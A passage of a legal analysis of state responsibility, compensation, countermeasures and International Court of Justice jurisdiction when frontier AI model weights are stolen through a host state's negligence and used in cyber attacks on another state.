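The ICJ's first case, *Corfu Channel*, is State B's best answer. British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946. The Court held Albania responsible for the damage and deaths because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning, even though the Court did not find that Albania had laid them. Someone else's deliberate act therefore does not necessarily break the causal link, especially if the duty exists to protect others from acts of that kind.

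Gattini suggests that the Court could have distinguished *Corfu Channel* from the Srebrenica case because the massacre took place outside Serbia's territory. The weights were stolen inside State A's territory, so on this point State B's position is closer to Britain's than to Bosnia's. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Albania knew that the mines were there, while State A knew only that a theft was possible.

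If State A is one of several causes, it is less certain whether it must pay for all the damage or only a share. Two of the International Law Commission's special rapporteurs, the experts who prepared its drafts, disagreed. Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz thought a state's liability should be proportionate to its part in the damage, while James Crawford thought there should be no reduction. The Commission's commentary mostly follows Crawford, but accepts that an identifiable part of an injury can sometimes be attributed to one cause alone. For example, if the attackers destroyed one database with a password they had bought elsewhere, without using the model, State A would not have to pay for that database.

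The ICJ has left room for both views. In the Uganda case, it held that concurrent causes do not by themselves exempt a state from making reparation. It also observed that where several actors contributed to an injury, responsibility for part of it should in certain situations be allocated among them. The Court repeated both points in the climate opinion. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, notes that commentators consider the allocation statement significant in principle but think it leaves much undetermined.

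For State B, the difference could be hundreds of millions of dollars. If a tribunal assigned half the responsibility to the gang, State B would have to recover that half from criminals whom nobody may ever find. If the tribunal followed Crawford, State A would pay the whole sum and could try to recover some of it from the gang. In either case, State B could claim against State A first. The Court said in the climate opinion that an injured state can invoke one state's responsibility without invoking that of every other state that may be responsible. However, State B could not collect more than its total loss.

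Time also weakens the claim. The International Law Commission excludes injury that is too remote. Relevant factors may include how direct or foreseeable the harm was and whether the broken rule was meant to prevent harm of that kind. If the stolen model is good at attacking computer networks, a claim over a network attack a month after the theft should meet this test easily. A claim over an attack three years later is harder, because by then anyone might be able to download an equally capable model legally, in which case the attackers would have managed just as well without the stolen one.

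### What the Court has awarded, and whether states paid

In December 1949, the Court fixed the compensation in *Corfu Channel* at £843,947. Most of this was to replace the destroyer *Saumarez*, which was beyond repair. Albania did not take part in that stage of the case and did not pay. The two governments settled only in 1992, when Albania agreed to pay $2 million under an arrangement that also covered gold in British custody.

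Costa Rica received much less money but got it much faster. Nicaragua had dug channels in a protected wetland on Costa Rican territory, and Costa Rica claimed $6.7 million. The Court awarded $378,890.59, about 6% of the claim. According to ESCR-Net, Nicaragua told the Court that it had transferred the full amount on 8 March 2018, more than three weeks before the deadline. LatinNews reports that Costa Rica confirmed receipt.

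The largest part of that award, $236,032.16, was for costs and expenses that Costa Rica incurred because of Nicaragua's activities. Only $120,000 was for the loss of environmental goods and services, such as trees and habitat, and $2,708.39 was for restoring the wetland. The rest was interest. If State B keeps records of what it spends responding to an incident, it may find that spending easier to recover than the underlying damage.

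The Congo claimed $11 billion from Uganda over a war that lasted from 1998 to 2003. In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2022), the ICJ awarded $325 million, about 3% of the claim. Panafrican News Agency reports that $225 million of this was for harm to people, $60 million for natural resources and $40 million for property. Hundreds of thousands of people died in the war, but the judges found that the Congo had not proved Uganda's responsibility for more than 15,000 of the deaths, according to The Citizen's *UN court orders Uganda to pay DR Congo $325m as war damages* (2022).

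The Court set these amounts as global sums, which are single figures for whole categories of loss. The judges choose each figure from within the range the evidence supports, taking fairness into account. The Court said it would do this only exceptionally, when a state has clearly caused a substantiated injury but nobody can calculate its exact size. Luke Moffett of Queen's University Belfast, quoted in *The ups and downs of a historic ruling on reparations*, called the total award the largest by an international court for gross human rights violations, though it fell far short of the claim.

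Uganda was to pay five annual instalments of $65 million from September 2022 to September 2026, with 6% interest on late payments, according to Ventura's *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*. It paid the first instalment in September 2022. The Independent reports that the Court was satisfied Uganda could afford the total, so it did not have to decide whether a poor state should pay less. A country rich enough to host a frontier AI developer could hardly argue that it is too poor to pay in full.

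### Which of State B's losses count

State B may have suffered harm for which it has no bills, and some of the costs it was billed for may be hard to justify. The following table sorts the likely heads of loss.

| Loss | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing or replacing systems damaged in the attack | Recoverable | Direct damage with a measurable cost |
| Emergency defence during and just after the attack | Recoverable, if reasonable | The attack made the spending necessary |
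| Profits that State B's companies lost while their networks were down | Doubtful | Recoverable in principle, but only with good evidence of what they would have earned |
| Permanent upgrades to State B's networks | Doubtful | State B might have needed them anyway |
| Later attacks with other copies of the model | Doubtful | The link to State A's failure weakens over time |
| Lost technological lead | Unrecoverable in most cases | No reliable price, uncertain cause, and perhaps outside the purpose of the duty |

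Emergency defence spending will often need to be divided up. If $40 million of State B's $150 million went on equipment it had already planned to buy the following year, State A should not have to pay for the equipment itself, though it might owe the extra cost of buying it early.

The lost lead is potentially the largest loss and the least suitable for compensation. Suppose State B's own developers were six months ahead of a rival country, and the rival caught up by studying the stolen model. Six months of national advantage has no market price. The rival's engineers might also have caught up without the model. And if the treaty aims to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, a tribunal could decide that the treaty was never meant to protect one party's lead over another.

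A company's commercial loss is a little easier to value. If a State B developer had stored its own model in a State A data centre, it might be able to show that customers cancelled contracts after a cheap copy appeared. A general claim that the company would have dominated the market would be too speculative.

### The claim in figures

Assume now that the tribunal accepts the full $550 million as the right kind of loss and finds that the attackers used the stolen model. The remaining question is whether the theft would have succeeded even if State A had enforced the repair. Experts put that chance at 30%, so there is a 70% chance that enforcement would have prevented the loss. Real experts could rarely agree on such a precise number.

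| Approach | Calculation | State B receives | Has the ICJ accepted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | Full loss if causation is sufficiently certain, otherwise nothing | $550 million or $0 | Yes, in substance: full liability in *Corfu Channel*, no money in the Srebrenica case |
| Reduction for the chance of a theft anyway | $550 million × 0.7 | $385 million | No |
| Global sum | No formula; a figure within the range supported by the evidence | Perhaps $400 million, if the evidence supports between $320 million and $550 million | Yes, exceptionally, in the Uganda case |

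Under the all-or-nothing approach, the outcome depends on how certain the tribunal needs to be. A 70% chance would be enough if State B only had to show that its account was more likely than not. The Court has never attached a percentage to "sufficiently direct and certain", and in the Srebrenica case it required proof at a high level of certainty that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide. A tribunal that required that much certainty about causation might well award State B nothing.

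A reduction for the chance that the theft would have happened anyway avoids this cliff edge. It also gives State A a reason to take precautions that are useful but not certain to work, because each one would lower the probability that it has to pay. But it replaces a hard factual question with a percentage that experts on both sides can dispute indefinitely. The ICJ's remark about allocating responsibility is not an endorsement of this method, because dividing a loss among those who caused it is different from discounting it for doubt about whether a state caused it at all.

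A global sum deals with doubts about the amount of the loss and only indirectly with doubts about its cause. In the example, State B has invoices for $320 million and its companies' estimates for the other $230 million, so a tribunal could reasonably choose a figure between $320 million and $550 million. A pessimistic estimate would instead use the percentages awarded in earlier cases. The Congo was awarded 3% of its claim and Costa Rica 6%, which would give State B about $16 million or $31 million. Those percentages reflect the size of the two claims and the quality of the evidence more than any rule, and a claimant with careful records should do better.

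### When the claimant contributed to its own loss

Article 39 of the ILC Articles requires a tribunal to take account of any wilful or negligent contribution to the injury by the injured state, or by a person or company on whose behalf it is claiming. The International Law Commission's commentary gives the example of a state that unlawfully detains another state's ship. If the ship is damaged during the detention because its captain was negligent, the detaining state may only have to return it in its damaged condition.

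Suppose $80 million of State B's damage was in hospital systems that it had left without security updates for a year, despite repeated alerts. If those updates would have stopped the attack on the hospitals, a tribunal could deduct the whole $80 million, leaving a claim of $470 million. The 30% reduction from the table would then lower the claim to $329 million. A minor lapse should not count, because Article 39 is about a serious lack of care for one's own interests, and few large organisations keep every computer up to date. State B must also take reasonable steps to limit the damage once it knows about the attack.

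The position is more awkward if State B's own intelligence service was involved. There are several possible versions of this:

- **State B's service stole the weights and then lost them.** Criminals copied the model from the service's servers and used it to attack State B. Its own wilful act was an essential step towards the loss, so a tribunal would probably award little or nothing.
- **State B's service made a separate copy.** The criminals took theirs independently through the same flaw. State B's theft did not contribute to the attack, so Article 39 would not obviously reduce the claim, though State A would certainly accuse State B of bad faith.
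- **State B's service knew about the flaw and kept quiet.** It may have wanted to go on using the flaw itself. A warning could have prevented the criminals' theft, so State A could argue that this silence was a wilful omission that contributed to the loss.

State B could not avoid Article 39 by arguing that international law tolerates espionage, because the article covers wilful or negligent conduct even when it is lawful. A state in any of these positions might prefer not to sue, because the proceedings could reveal what its spies had been doing. In all three versions, State C could still demand that State A fix the flaw.

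### Compensation without proof of a wrong

Some of these problems arise because State B has to prove that State A did something unlawful. Walton, in *Duties Owed* (2017), proposes a different basis for claims about cyber attacks that fall short of a use of force. A state would have a duty to prevent and redress serious cross-border harm. If such harm occurred, the state would first owe compensation, without any finding that its conduct was wrongful. It would commit an internationally wrongful act only if it then refused redress, and the injured state could take countermeasures only after that refusal.

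Under the proposal, a state that carries out a cyber attack itself would be liable however careful it had been, because it could have refrained. For attacks that private actors launch from its territory or through its infrastructure, a state would be liable only if it had failed to exercise due diligence. Walton argues that governments may be more willing to pay when payment does not imply a confession.

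This would help in some cases, such as when a government's own hackers use stolen weights to attack State B and the attack accidentally spreads to State C. Both victims could then claim without proving that the hackers were careless or intended the damage. It would help much less with State B's claim against State A, because the thieves were private criminals. State B would still have to prove that State A failed to exercise due diligence, even though the immediate consequence would be called liability and not responsibility.

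Walton's proposal also leaves the problem of causation, because liability still requires a causal link between the activity and the harm. The theft of the weights alone would not trigger liability, because Walton excludes espionage that only extracts information unless it causes sufficient damage or coercion. Walton would also deny compensation to states that make unreasonably little effort to protect themselves, which raises much the same arguments as Article 39.

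It is doubtful whether customary law already contains such a duty. Walton relies on *Trail Smelter*, *Corfu Channel* and various payments for pollution and weapons tests, but accepts that other scholars reject liability of this kind outside environmental law. The International Law Commission's long project on the subject produced no general regime. In the climate opinion, as Foster notes, the ICJ said only that international law could develop strict liability for acts that are not wrongful, which does not give a claimant an existing rule to rely on.

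The idea is more promising as a treaty clause. Under a 1972 convention on space objects, the launching state is absolutely liable for damage that its object causes on the ground. An AI treaty could likewise make the host state pay for attacks with weights stolen from its developers, however good the security had been. State B would then need to prove only that the attackers used the stolen model, not that better security would have stopped the theft. But nearly all the liability would fall on the few countries with frontier developers, mainly the United States and China. They might accept liability capped at a modest sum, but are unlikely to accept unlimited liability for thefts that they had made every reasonable effort to prevent.

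## Countermeasures by other states

If State A neither fixes its security flaw nor pays compensation, and State B has no court to take it to, State B may have to apply pressure itself, because no international police force will make State A comply. It can start with retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful response. To go further and breach an obligation it owes State A, it must meet the conditions for a countermeasure, a non-forcible act that would normally be unlawful but that the law temporarily permits to make a responsible state comply.

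### Responses that need no legal excuse

The International Law Commission's examples of retorsion include embargoes, the withdrawal of voluntary aid and limits on diplomatic relations. State B could recall its ambassador, expel State A's diplomats, end a voluntary research partnership or stop its ministries from buying services from State A's developer. The ILC Articles do not regulate retorsion, so State B need not give notice or prove that State A broke any rule. This makes retorsion the safest response while the facts of a leak are in dispute.

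Whether a response counts as retorsion depends on the treaties between the two states. If State B never promised to supply State A with AI chips, it can stop selling them. If a trade agreement guarantees the supply, stopping sales breaches the agreement and needs an excuse. When European states banned Argentine imports during the 1982 Falklands conflict, for instance, they also suspended Argentina's rights under separate agreements on textiles and on mutton and lamb.

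### The steps of a countermeasure

Lawyers used to call countermeasures reprisals, a word that also covered the use of force. According to GCSP's *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2024), a guide from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, one of the first tribunals to use the newer term did so in 1978. Articles 49 to 53 of the ILC Articles set out what State B would have to do:

1. Make sure that State A has actually breached an obligation. An honest but mistaken belief is not enough, and if State B is wrong, its own response is a wrongful act.
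2. Call on State A to end the breach and make reparation. After months of negotiation, State B will usually have done this already.
3. Notify State A of the decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. State B can send this notice together with the demand.
4. Stop performing one or more obligations that it owes to State A. The effect must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights in question. As far as possible, State B should choose a step that it can later reverse.
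5. Resume performance as soon as State A has ended the breach and made reparation.

State B may take urgent countermeasures before giving notice if it needs them to preserve its rights. A temporary freeze on State A's assets could qualify, because the International Law Commission was concerned that a state might move its money out of foreign banks as soon as it expected countermeasures.

State B may not take countermeasures, and must suspend any it has begun, if the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is also pending before a court or tribunal whose decisions bind both sides. An arbitral tribunal counts only once its members are in place, and the UN Security Council does not count because it is a political body. The rule exists because a tribunal can usually order interim measures to protect State B while it hears the case. If State A ignores those orders or refuses to take part, State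 B may resume its countermeasures.

Most governments accept these rules as customary law, but some have doubts about the duty to notify and negotiate. Jackson and Paddeu, in *The Countermeasures of Others*, cite 1998 comments by the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany, though Germany seems to have changed its position later. Several states now say that they need not give notice of a cyber operation if that would expose sensitive capabilities. Withholding a treaty benefit exposes no such capabilities, so State B would gain little by skipping notice.

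Negotiators can also replace the whole procedure for countermeasures. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, need permission from its Dispute Settlement Body before they suspend trade concessions. An AI treaty could require a finding of breach before any party responds, which would protect the accused state from a hasty accusation but delay the state that wants to respond.

### What State B may not do

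Article 50 bars countermeasures that involve the threat or use of force. State B cannot bomb the developer's data centre or send soldiers to seize its servers, however careless State A has been. In its 2021 position on international law in cyberspace, Australia applies the same limit to cyber countermeasures.

Countermeasures must also respect fundamental human rights and the humanitarian rules that forbid reprisals against protected people. They cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart, such as the prohibition of genocide or torture. If State A's negligence led to an attack on State B's hospitals, State B still could not disable State A's hospitals in response.

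Throughout the dispute, State B must also follow any dispute settlement procedure that already applies between the two states, and respect the inviolability of diplomats, embassies and their archives. These duties continue because they help to end the dispute. State B may send State A's diplomats home, but it may not arrest them or search their embassy for evidence about the leak.

### Two cases on proportionality

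The 1978 *Air Services* arbitration concerned Pan Am's flights from the American west coast. France had refused to let the airline switch to an aircraft of a different size in London. The United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles, which was a somewhat harsher measure economically.

The tribunal nevertheless accepted the American response, finding that it did not appear "clearly disproportionate". Comparing the airlines' losses was not enough, because the United States was also defending a principle on which it had built air agreements with many other countries. The arbitrators admitted they could make only a very approximate judgement on the evidence they had. One of them, Reuter, accepted the legal test but seriously doubted that the American measures met it.

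Hungary breached its 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia by refusing to complete a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river. In 1997, the ICJ held that this countermeasure was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its equitable share of a common river and had continuing effects on the surrounding ecology. The Court therefore did not rule on whether a countermeasure must be reversible.

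Judging by the two cases, imposing a temporary economic loss in the same field as the breach is relatively easy to defend, even if nobody can match the amounts exactly. Taking control of something that both states are entitled to share is much riskier. If States A and B jointly owned a research supercomputer, for example, State B should not respond to the leak by keeping all of the machine's capacity.

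### Withholding a treaty benefit from State A

Suppose a separate treaty obliges State B to supply State A with $50 million worth of chip-making equipment a month. State B demands that State A fix the flaw and compensate it for the attack. State A denies any breach. State B then gives notice, offers talks and stops the deliveries.

State B would have a good case that its response was proportionate. After six months, it has withheld equipment worth $300 million, less than its $550 million loss. The equipment is related to AI, and State B can resume shipments whenever State A complies. State A also ignored its own inspector for eight months, which adds to the gravity of its breach.

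However, the price of the equipment may be a poor measure of the harm. If State A's factories stand idle, the cost to its economy could reach several billion dollars. A tribunal would look at the effects of the countermeasure, so State B would do better to suspend only part of the deliveries at first and increase the pressure if State A continues to refuse. Companies that lose business as a result cannot complain under the law of countermeasures unless they have rights of their own.

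State B would be making a mistake in both law and policy if it responded in kind by neglecting the security of its own developers' weights. It owes its weight-security duty to all the parties, so State A's breach does not excuse State B from its duty to State C.

Proof may be the greatest legal difficulty. According to *Scenario 06*, a legal exercise from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, the state taking countermeasures bears the burden of proof, and international courts tend to require clear and convincing evidence. The inspector's report is in State A's files, so State B might have to act on leaked or secret information and risk a later ruling that its suspicions were wrong.

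The other problem is that the effect of countermeasures depends on the relative power of the states. Jackson and Paddeu quote a Brazilian delegate who told the UN in 1992 that countermeasures "actually heightened" the inequality of states, and an Argentine delegate who in effect replied four years later that without them the injured state could become the main victim. Both had a point. If State A is a major power that can buy its equipment elsewhere, an embargo by State B may hurt only State B's exporters. But if State B makes a component that nobody else can supply, it could get State A to take its complaint seriously, even if State B is small. Major powers use countermeasures too, and the United States announced some in 2023 over Russia's violations of the New START nuclear arms treaty.

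### What pressure can achieve after the theft

No countermeasure will bring the weights back under the developer's control. This is a legal problem as well as a practical one, because State B may take countermeasures only to make State A comply, not to punish it.

State B can still legitimately demand compensation and help in finding the copies that are still traceable. If the flaw remains open and the duty requires State A to close it, State B can demand that too. The International Law Commission explains that countermeasures may serve to obtain reparation even after the wrongful act has ended. Otherwise a state could cause serious damage, stop, refuse to pay and be safe from any response.

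Once State A has closed the flaw and offered full compensation, State B has little left to enforce through countermeasures. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that a state could properly continue them just to obtain an apology or another form of satisfaction. Using them to obtain guarantees of non-repetition raises similar concerns. State B could argue that eight months of neglect make outside audits more important than an apology, but its case for countermeasures would be weaker than when it was seeking compensation.

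The amount of compensation poses a further risk for State B. State A may offer $200 million and say that better security would probably not have stopped the thieves. Until a tribunal rules on causation, State B cannot be certain that it is entitled to more. If it keeps withholding equipment after the offer and a tribunal later finds that $200 million was enough, that continued withholding was unlawful. Arbitration would be a sensible solution for both states. If they agreed to it, State B would have to resume deliveries once the tribunal was in place, provided that the breach had ceased.

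State B must also not use a temporary measure to gain a permanent advantage, for example by keeping State A short of equipment until State A's developer falls a generation behind. No payment or repair by State A would undo that loss. According to the Commission's commentary, inflicting irreparable damage could amount to punishment.

If the treaty makes an unrepaired flaw a breach in itself, countermeasures would be most useful before a theft. But until someone attacks State B, the breach does not specially affect any state, so no party clearly has the right to take countermeasures unless the parties' obligations depend on one another so closely that every breach injures them all. Otherwise, the parties would have to rely on retorsion, or on a treaty clause that lets any of them withhold benefits over an unrepaired flaw.

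### Whether State C may join in

State C can demand that State A close the flaw and compensate State B, but it is much less certain whether State C may break its own promises to State A in support of those demands.

Article 54 of the ILC's 2001 articles preserves State C's right to take "lawful measures" but does not settle whether these include countermeasures. Jackson and Paddeu count 35 states that addressed the question at the UN in 2000 and 2001. The five Nordic countries and Mongolia were in favour, thirteen states were against, including China, Brazil, Israel and Iran, and ten were cautious.

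The debate revived in 2019, when Estonia's president said that states should be able to help the victim of a cyber operation by taking countermeasures of their own. Delerue's *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* found that eleven of the 33 states with published positions on international law in cyberspace had addressed the question by 2025. They often confuse two possible justifications for countermeasures by State C: that State A owed the duty to State C too, or that State B asked State C for help.

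| State and year of position | State C acts because State A owed it the duty too | State C acts because State B asked |
|---|---|---|
| Austria (2024) | Permitted | No view |
| Canada (2022) | No view | Not permitted at present |
| Colombia (2025) | Permitted | No view |
| Costa Rica (2023) | Permitted | Permitted |
| Denmark (2023) | In favour | Unclear |
| Estonia (2021) | No view | Permitted |
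| France (2019) | No view | Not permitted |
| Ireland (2023) | Permitted | Permitted |
| New Zealand (2020) | No view | Open to it in limited circumstances |
| Poland (2022) | Permitted | No view |
| United Kingdom (2022) | Unclear | Unclear |

State C's position is weaker than the table makes it look. Poland and Ireland refer in particular to breaches of peremptory norms, and Poland gives the prohibition of aggression as its example. Ignoring an inspector's report is far less serious, so even these governments might not approve of State C's countermeasures.

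Neither the United States nor China is among the eleven. In 2017, a Chinese representative urged states to avoid introducing "force, deterrence and countermeasures into cyberspace", and China's 2021 position paper did not mention countermeasures. EU Cyber Direct, an EU-funded project on cyber diplomacy, describes a Chinese view that, without an international consensus, it remains unclear how the law of state responsibility applies in cyberspace. The wider UN talks did not produce that consensus. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026) notes that the final report of the 2021–2025 working group on digital security recorded "diverse views" on state responsibility and due diligence.

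These statements are about cyber operations, and governments could agree on something different for AI. But State C would be relying on a disputed right against a state that might well reject it.

The main argument for letting a third state take countermeasures on a victim's behalf is fairness. A small victim may lack the expertise to respond, or may need all its specialists to defend its own networks. Supporters also argue that because states can defend each other against an armed attack, they should be able to help each other with milder measures. Jackson and Paddeu reject this comparison and find no present legal basis for such countermeasures. In 1986, the ICJ similarly held that Nicaragua's alleged acts against its neighbours could have justified proportionate countermeasures by those neighbours, but not by the United States. Crawford, the former ILC rapporteur, argued that the result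 might have been different if the neighbours had asked for help.

A more modest option is for State C to lend State B engineers or intelligence for State B's own countermeasure. Jackson and Paddeu think such assistance is plausibly lawful, though they see serious arguments against that view. Canada accepts that an injured state may ask for technical or legal help, provided it makes the decisions itself. State C's safest course is to coordinate its acts of retorsion with State B's countermeasures, for example by cancelling voluntary projects with State A in the week that State B stops its deliveries.

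### The copy in State D

Under Article 49, State B may direct countermeasures only against the responsible state, and State D did nothing to cause the leak. State A's breach therefore does not excuse State B for breaking into servers in State D and deleting the copy there. Deleting data also interferes with State D's sovereignty more seriously than copying it does.

State D could become responsible through its own conduct, which is the subject of CCDCOE's hypothetical case. Attackers using servers in a technically advanced country cause an air crash abroad. The victim state asks the host country to identify them and shut down the servers. The host does nothing, saying its law does not let it interfere with privately owned equipment. The victim then overloads hundreds of the host's government servers, cutting off online prescriptions, tax returns and transport tickets.

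CCDCOE assumes that due diligence is a binding duty in cyberspace and finds that the host breached it. The host was able to act, knew of the danger by the time it received the request, and could not use its domestic law as an excuse. The victim's response is harder to justify, and CCDCOE does not decide whether it was proportionate. The risk of another fatal attack supports the response, but the response also disrupted services that had nothing to do with the attackers.

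States disagree about whether the duty binds them. CCDCOE lists Australia, France, Germany and Japan among the states that accept it, but Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada do not treat it as settled law.

State B should therefore first send State D the evidence and the location of the servers, and ask it to seize the servers. If attackers are running the model there to attack State B, and State D knows this but refuses to take feasible steps to stop them, State B has a reasonable argument for countermeasures against State D. The argument is much weaker if the copy is only in storage, because CCDCOE's test requires an operation that violates the victim's rights and has serious adverse consequences, and an unused copy has not yet done either.

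### A plea of necessity

State B might instead admit that deleting the copy breached State D's rights but plead necessity under Article 25. Necessity can be invoked against a state that has done nothing wrong, so the conditions are strict. State B must face a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest, and the deletion must be the only way to protect that interest. The deletion must also not seriously impair an essential interest of State D. State B loses the plea if it contributed substantially to the situation, as it might have if its own intelligence service stole the weights and then lost them.

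Suppose attackers are using a copy of the model on State D's servers to break into the control systems of State B's power grid, and State D's authorities do not answer urgent calls. State B remotely deletes the copy and leaves everything else on the servers alone. If this stops the attack, State B has a serious argument that the deletion was lawful.

State B's plea of necessity would probably fail if the copy had not been used. The International Law Commission requires evidence of a real peril and says that necessity is unavailable if another lawful method exists, even a slower or more expensive one. State B could ask State D to seize the server. State B would also have to explain how deleting one copy would protect it if the same weights were available elsewhere. State A would have a weaker case than State B if it wanted to delete the copy itself, because its own neglect helped to cause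 the problem.

A state that deletes a dangerous copy of another state's model weights cannot settle for itself whether it met the legal conditions for doing so, but there may be no court with jurisdiction to decide. In 1995, Canadian officials seized a Spanish fishing vessel on the high seas, saying that they had to stop overfishing. Spain considered the seizure unlawful and brought a case to the International Court of Justice, which found that it had no jurisdiction. Canada and the European Community settled the dispute, but neither gave up its legal position. A state that deletes a copy of the weights might similarly never learn whether it acted lawfully.

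### Military action under the MIRI draft

Article 25 was not meant to excuse the use of force, which has its own rules. A November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would authorise force. Its Article XII would allow a party to take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that any state or other actor is working towards prohibited superintelligence, or is about to start. These actions range from cyber operations to military attacks on AI hardware.

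Under the draft, an action must be necessary and proportionate. Unless time is short, parties should first try other means, including sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. The acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the other country's government. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, reviews each action afterwards. If the council decided these reviews by consensus, as it would decide on inspections and amendments, either country could block a finding against itself.

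A leak of weights would not normally trigger Article XII. State A was negligent, but it was not trying to develop or deploy superintelligence. The criminals who stole the model would not trigger the article either if they only used it to attack computer networks. If somebody with enough chips began a prohibited training programme to turn the stolen model into a far more capable one, that project could become a target, wherever it was. A separate article lets the Executive Council respond to other violations of the agreement, for example by requiring extra monitoring.

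Scher and colleagues base Article XII on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. This is a weak basis because the Charter prohibits the threat or use of force but preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. According to Gronke and Steinbrecher, Singapore, New Zealand and Thailand were among the states in the UN talks on digital security that accepted self-defence against an imminent attack. Russia, Cuba and Syria urged extreme caution about applying the right to cyber operations at all, and the group reached no consensus. Even the broader view requires an imminent attack, whereas the feared disaster from superintelligence might be an accident that no government intended.

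The moral argument for Article XII is stronger than the legal one. If the project could kill everyone, waiting for an armed attack would make self-defence useless. But many states regard a rival's weapons programme as a threat to their survival, and the prohibition of force would mean little if each could attack based on its own prediction. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities among their precedents, but those strikes are evidence that states will use force in such cases, not that the law permits it.

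A treaty could help a little, because the parties would agree in advance not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression. A government under attack might still argue that it never consented to this particular strike or had withdrawn its consent. A treaty also cannot authorise acts that violate peremptory norms, which include the prohibition of aggression. Article XII also applies to countries outside the treaty, which would not have consented at all. The Security Council could lawfully authorise force against any country, but each of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, has a veto.

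Scher and colleagues include the power mainly as a deterrent. They argue that states are less likely to start a prohibited project if they know that others will stop it, and that written conditions make abuse less likely. The broader idea of deterring dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage is open to several objections. Governments may not be able to tell which projects have crossed the line, a mistaken attack could start a war, and a state that fears sabotage may hide its work. The threat would be especially weak against people holding copies of a stolen model, who may be hard to find and may have no large facility to lose.

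## The International Court of Justice and arbitration

An international court could settle a dispute between State A and State B without either side resorting to embargoes or sabotage, but it can hear a claim only against a state that has consented to its jurisdiction. ELAC (2023), an Oxford research institute on law and armed conflict, calls this a major difference from domestic law, where courts have compulsory power over everyone in the country. Arbitration, in which the parties choose the people who decide the case, also requires consent. If State A does not consent, State B may have a strong claim that no court or tribunal can hear.

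### How a state consents

Membership of the United Nations is not consent. All 193 members are parties to the ICJ's Statute, the treaty that governs the Court, but according to a 2025 budget document from the United Nations only 74 of them have accepted its jurisdiction as compulsory. A state can consent in four ways:

- **Special agreement.** Two states that already have a dispute agree to refer it to the Court and define the question together. State A might do this if it expected to win, or if it wanted State B to lift its countermeasures.
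- **Compromissory clause.** A treaty names a court or tribunal for disputes about that treaty. A state consents when it joins, before it knows who will sue or why.
- **Standing declaration.** Under Article 36(2) of the Statute, a state accepts the Court's jurisdiction in advance over legal disputes with any other state that has done the same.
- **Consent after filing.** A state can accept jurisdiction once another state has applied. Mali tried this route in September 2025 after accusing Algeria of destroying a military drone. The Court sent the application to Algeria but did not enter the case on its list, according to NUS Centre for International Law's *International Courts and Tribunals Bulletin* (2025).

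The last route occasionally works against a major power. In 2006 France agreed to let the Court decide Djibouti's claim about a criminal investigation file, and in 2008 the Court ruled against France on one point. But the stakes were low, and France had little reason to expect to owe much compensation.

A compromissory clause, which gives the Court jurisdiction over disputes about a treaty, is the most useful route to the Court for an AI treaty. The *Handbook on accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2014), which Switzerland's foreign ministry produced with six other governments, reports that more than 300 treaties gave the Court jurisdiction. It puts the share of the Court's cases that came through treaties at about 40%, compared with about 30% through standing declarations.

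A compromissory clause also limits what the judges may decide. In the Srebrenica case, the ICJ had jurisdiction only under the Genocide Convention, so it could not rule on other alleged violations of the laws of war or human rights, however grave. Under a compromissory clause in an AI treaty, State B could claim that State A failed to secure the weights, but not that State A violated State B's sovereignty.

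### What the five permanent members have accepted

The Security Council's five permanent members include the two countries that host most frontier AI developers. Of the five, only the United Kingdom has a standing declaration in force accepting the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, according to the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*.

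| State | Standing declaration |
|---|---|
| United States | Accepted in 1946; narrowed the acceptance on 6 April 1984; gave notice of termination on 7 October 1985 |
| China | On 5 December 1972, Beijing told the UN that it did not recognise the previous government's 1946 acceptance |
| Russia | None |
| United Kingdom | In force, in a version dated 22 February 2017 |
| France | Gave notice of termination on 10 January 1974, while Australia and New Zealand were suing it over nuclear tests |

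In 1987, on Mikhail Gorbachev's initiative, the five permanent members of the Security Council began talks on widening the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, but the encyclopedia article *Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* records no agreement. China still puts state consent first, and its deputy representative at the UN, Sun Lei, told the Security Council in October 2026 that the Court should adhere to that principle and use its powers prudently, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language news report *中方敦促国际法院确保国际法平等统一适用* (2026).

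The United Kingdom often cites its declaration as proof of its support for the Court, as its legal adviser did in the General Assembly (Langrish, in *The United Kingdom remains a steadfast supporter*), but the declaration has substantial exceptions. It excludes disputes with any current or former member of the Commonwealth, so Canada, India and Australia could not use it. A declaration can also exclude a whole technology. The United Kingdom's excludes disputes related to nuclear weapons unless the other nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty have consented and are taking part in the case.

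Two further terms of the United Kingdom's declaration would make it difficult to sue over a leak. A claimant must give six months' written notice before filing a claim, and the United Kingdom may add a new reservation at any time with immediate effect. If State A had a declaration like this, it could respond to State B's notice by excluding all disputes about AI before State B was allowed to file. Canada did something similar in 1994, when it excluded disputes over its enforcement measures against fishing vessels in part of the north-west Atlantic. Because of that reservation, the Court could not hear Spain's complaint about the vessel Canada seized the following year.

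The Swiss FDFA handbook explains that declarations are reciprocal, so a state that excludes a category of disputes lets any state it sues invoke the same exclusion. If State B had excluded military matters from its declaration and then sued State A, State A could rely on that exclusion.

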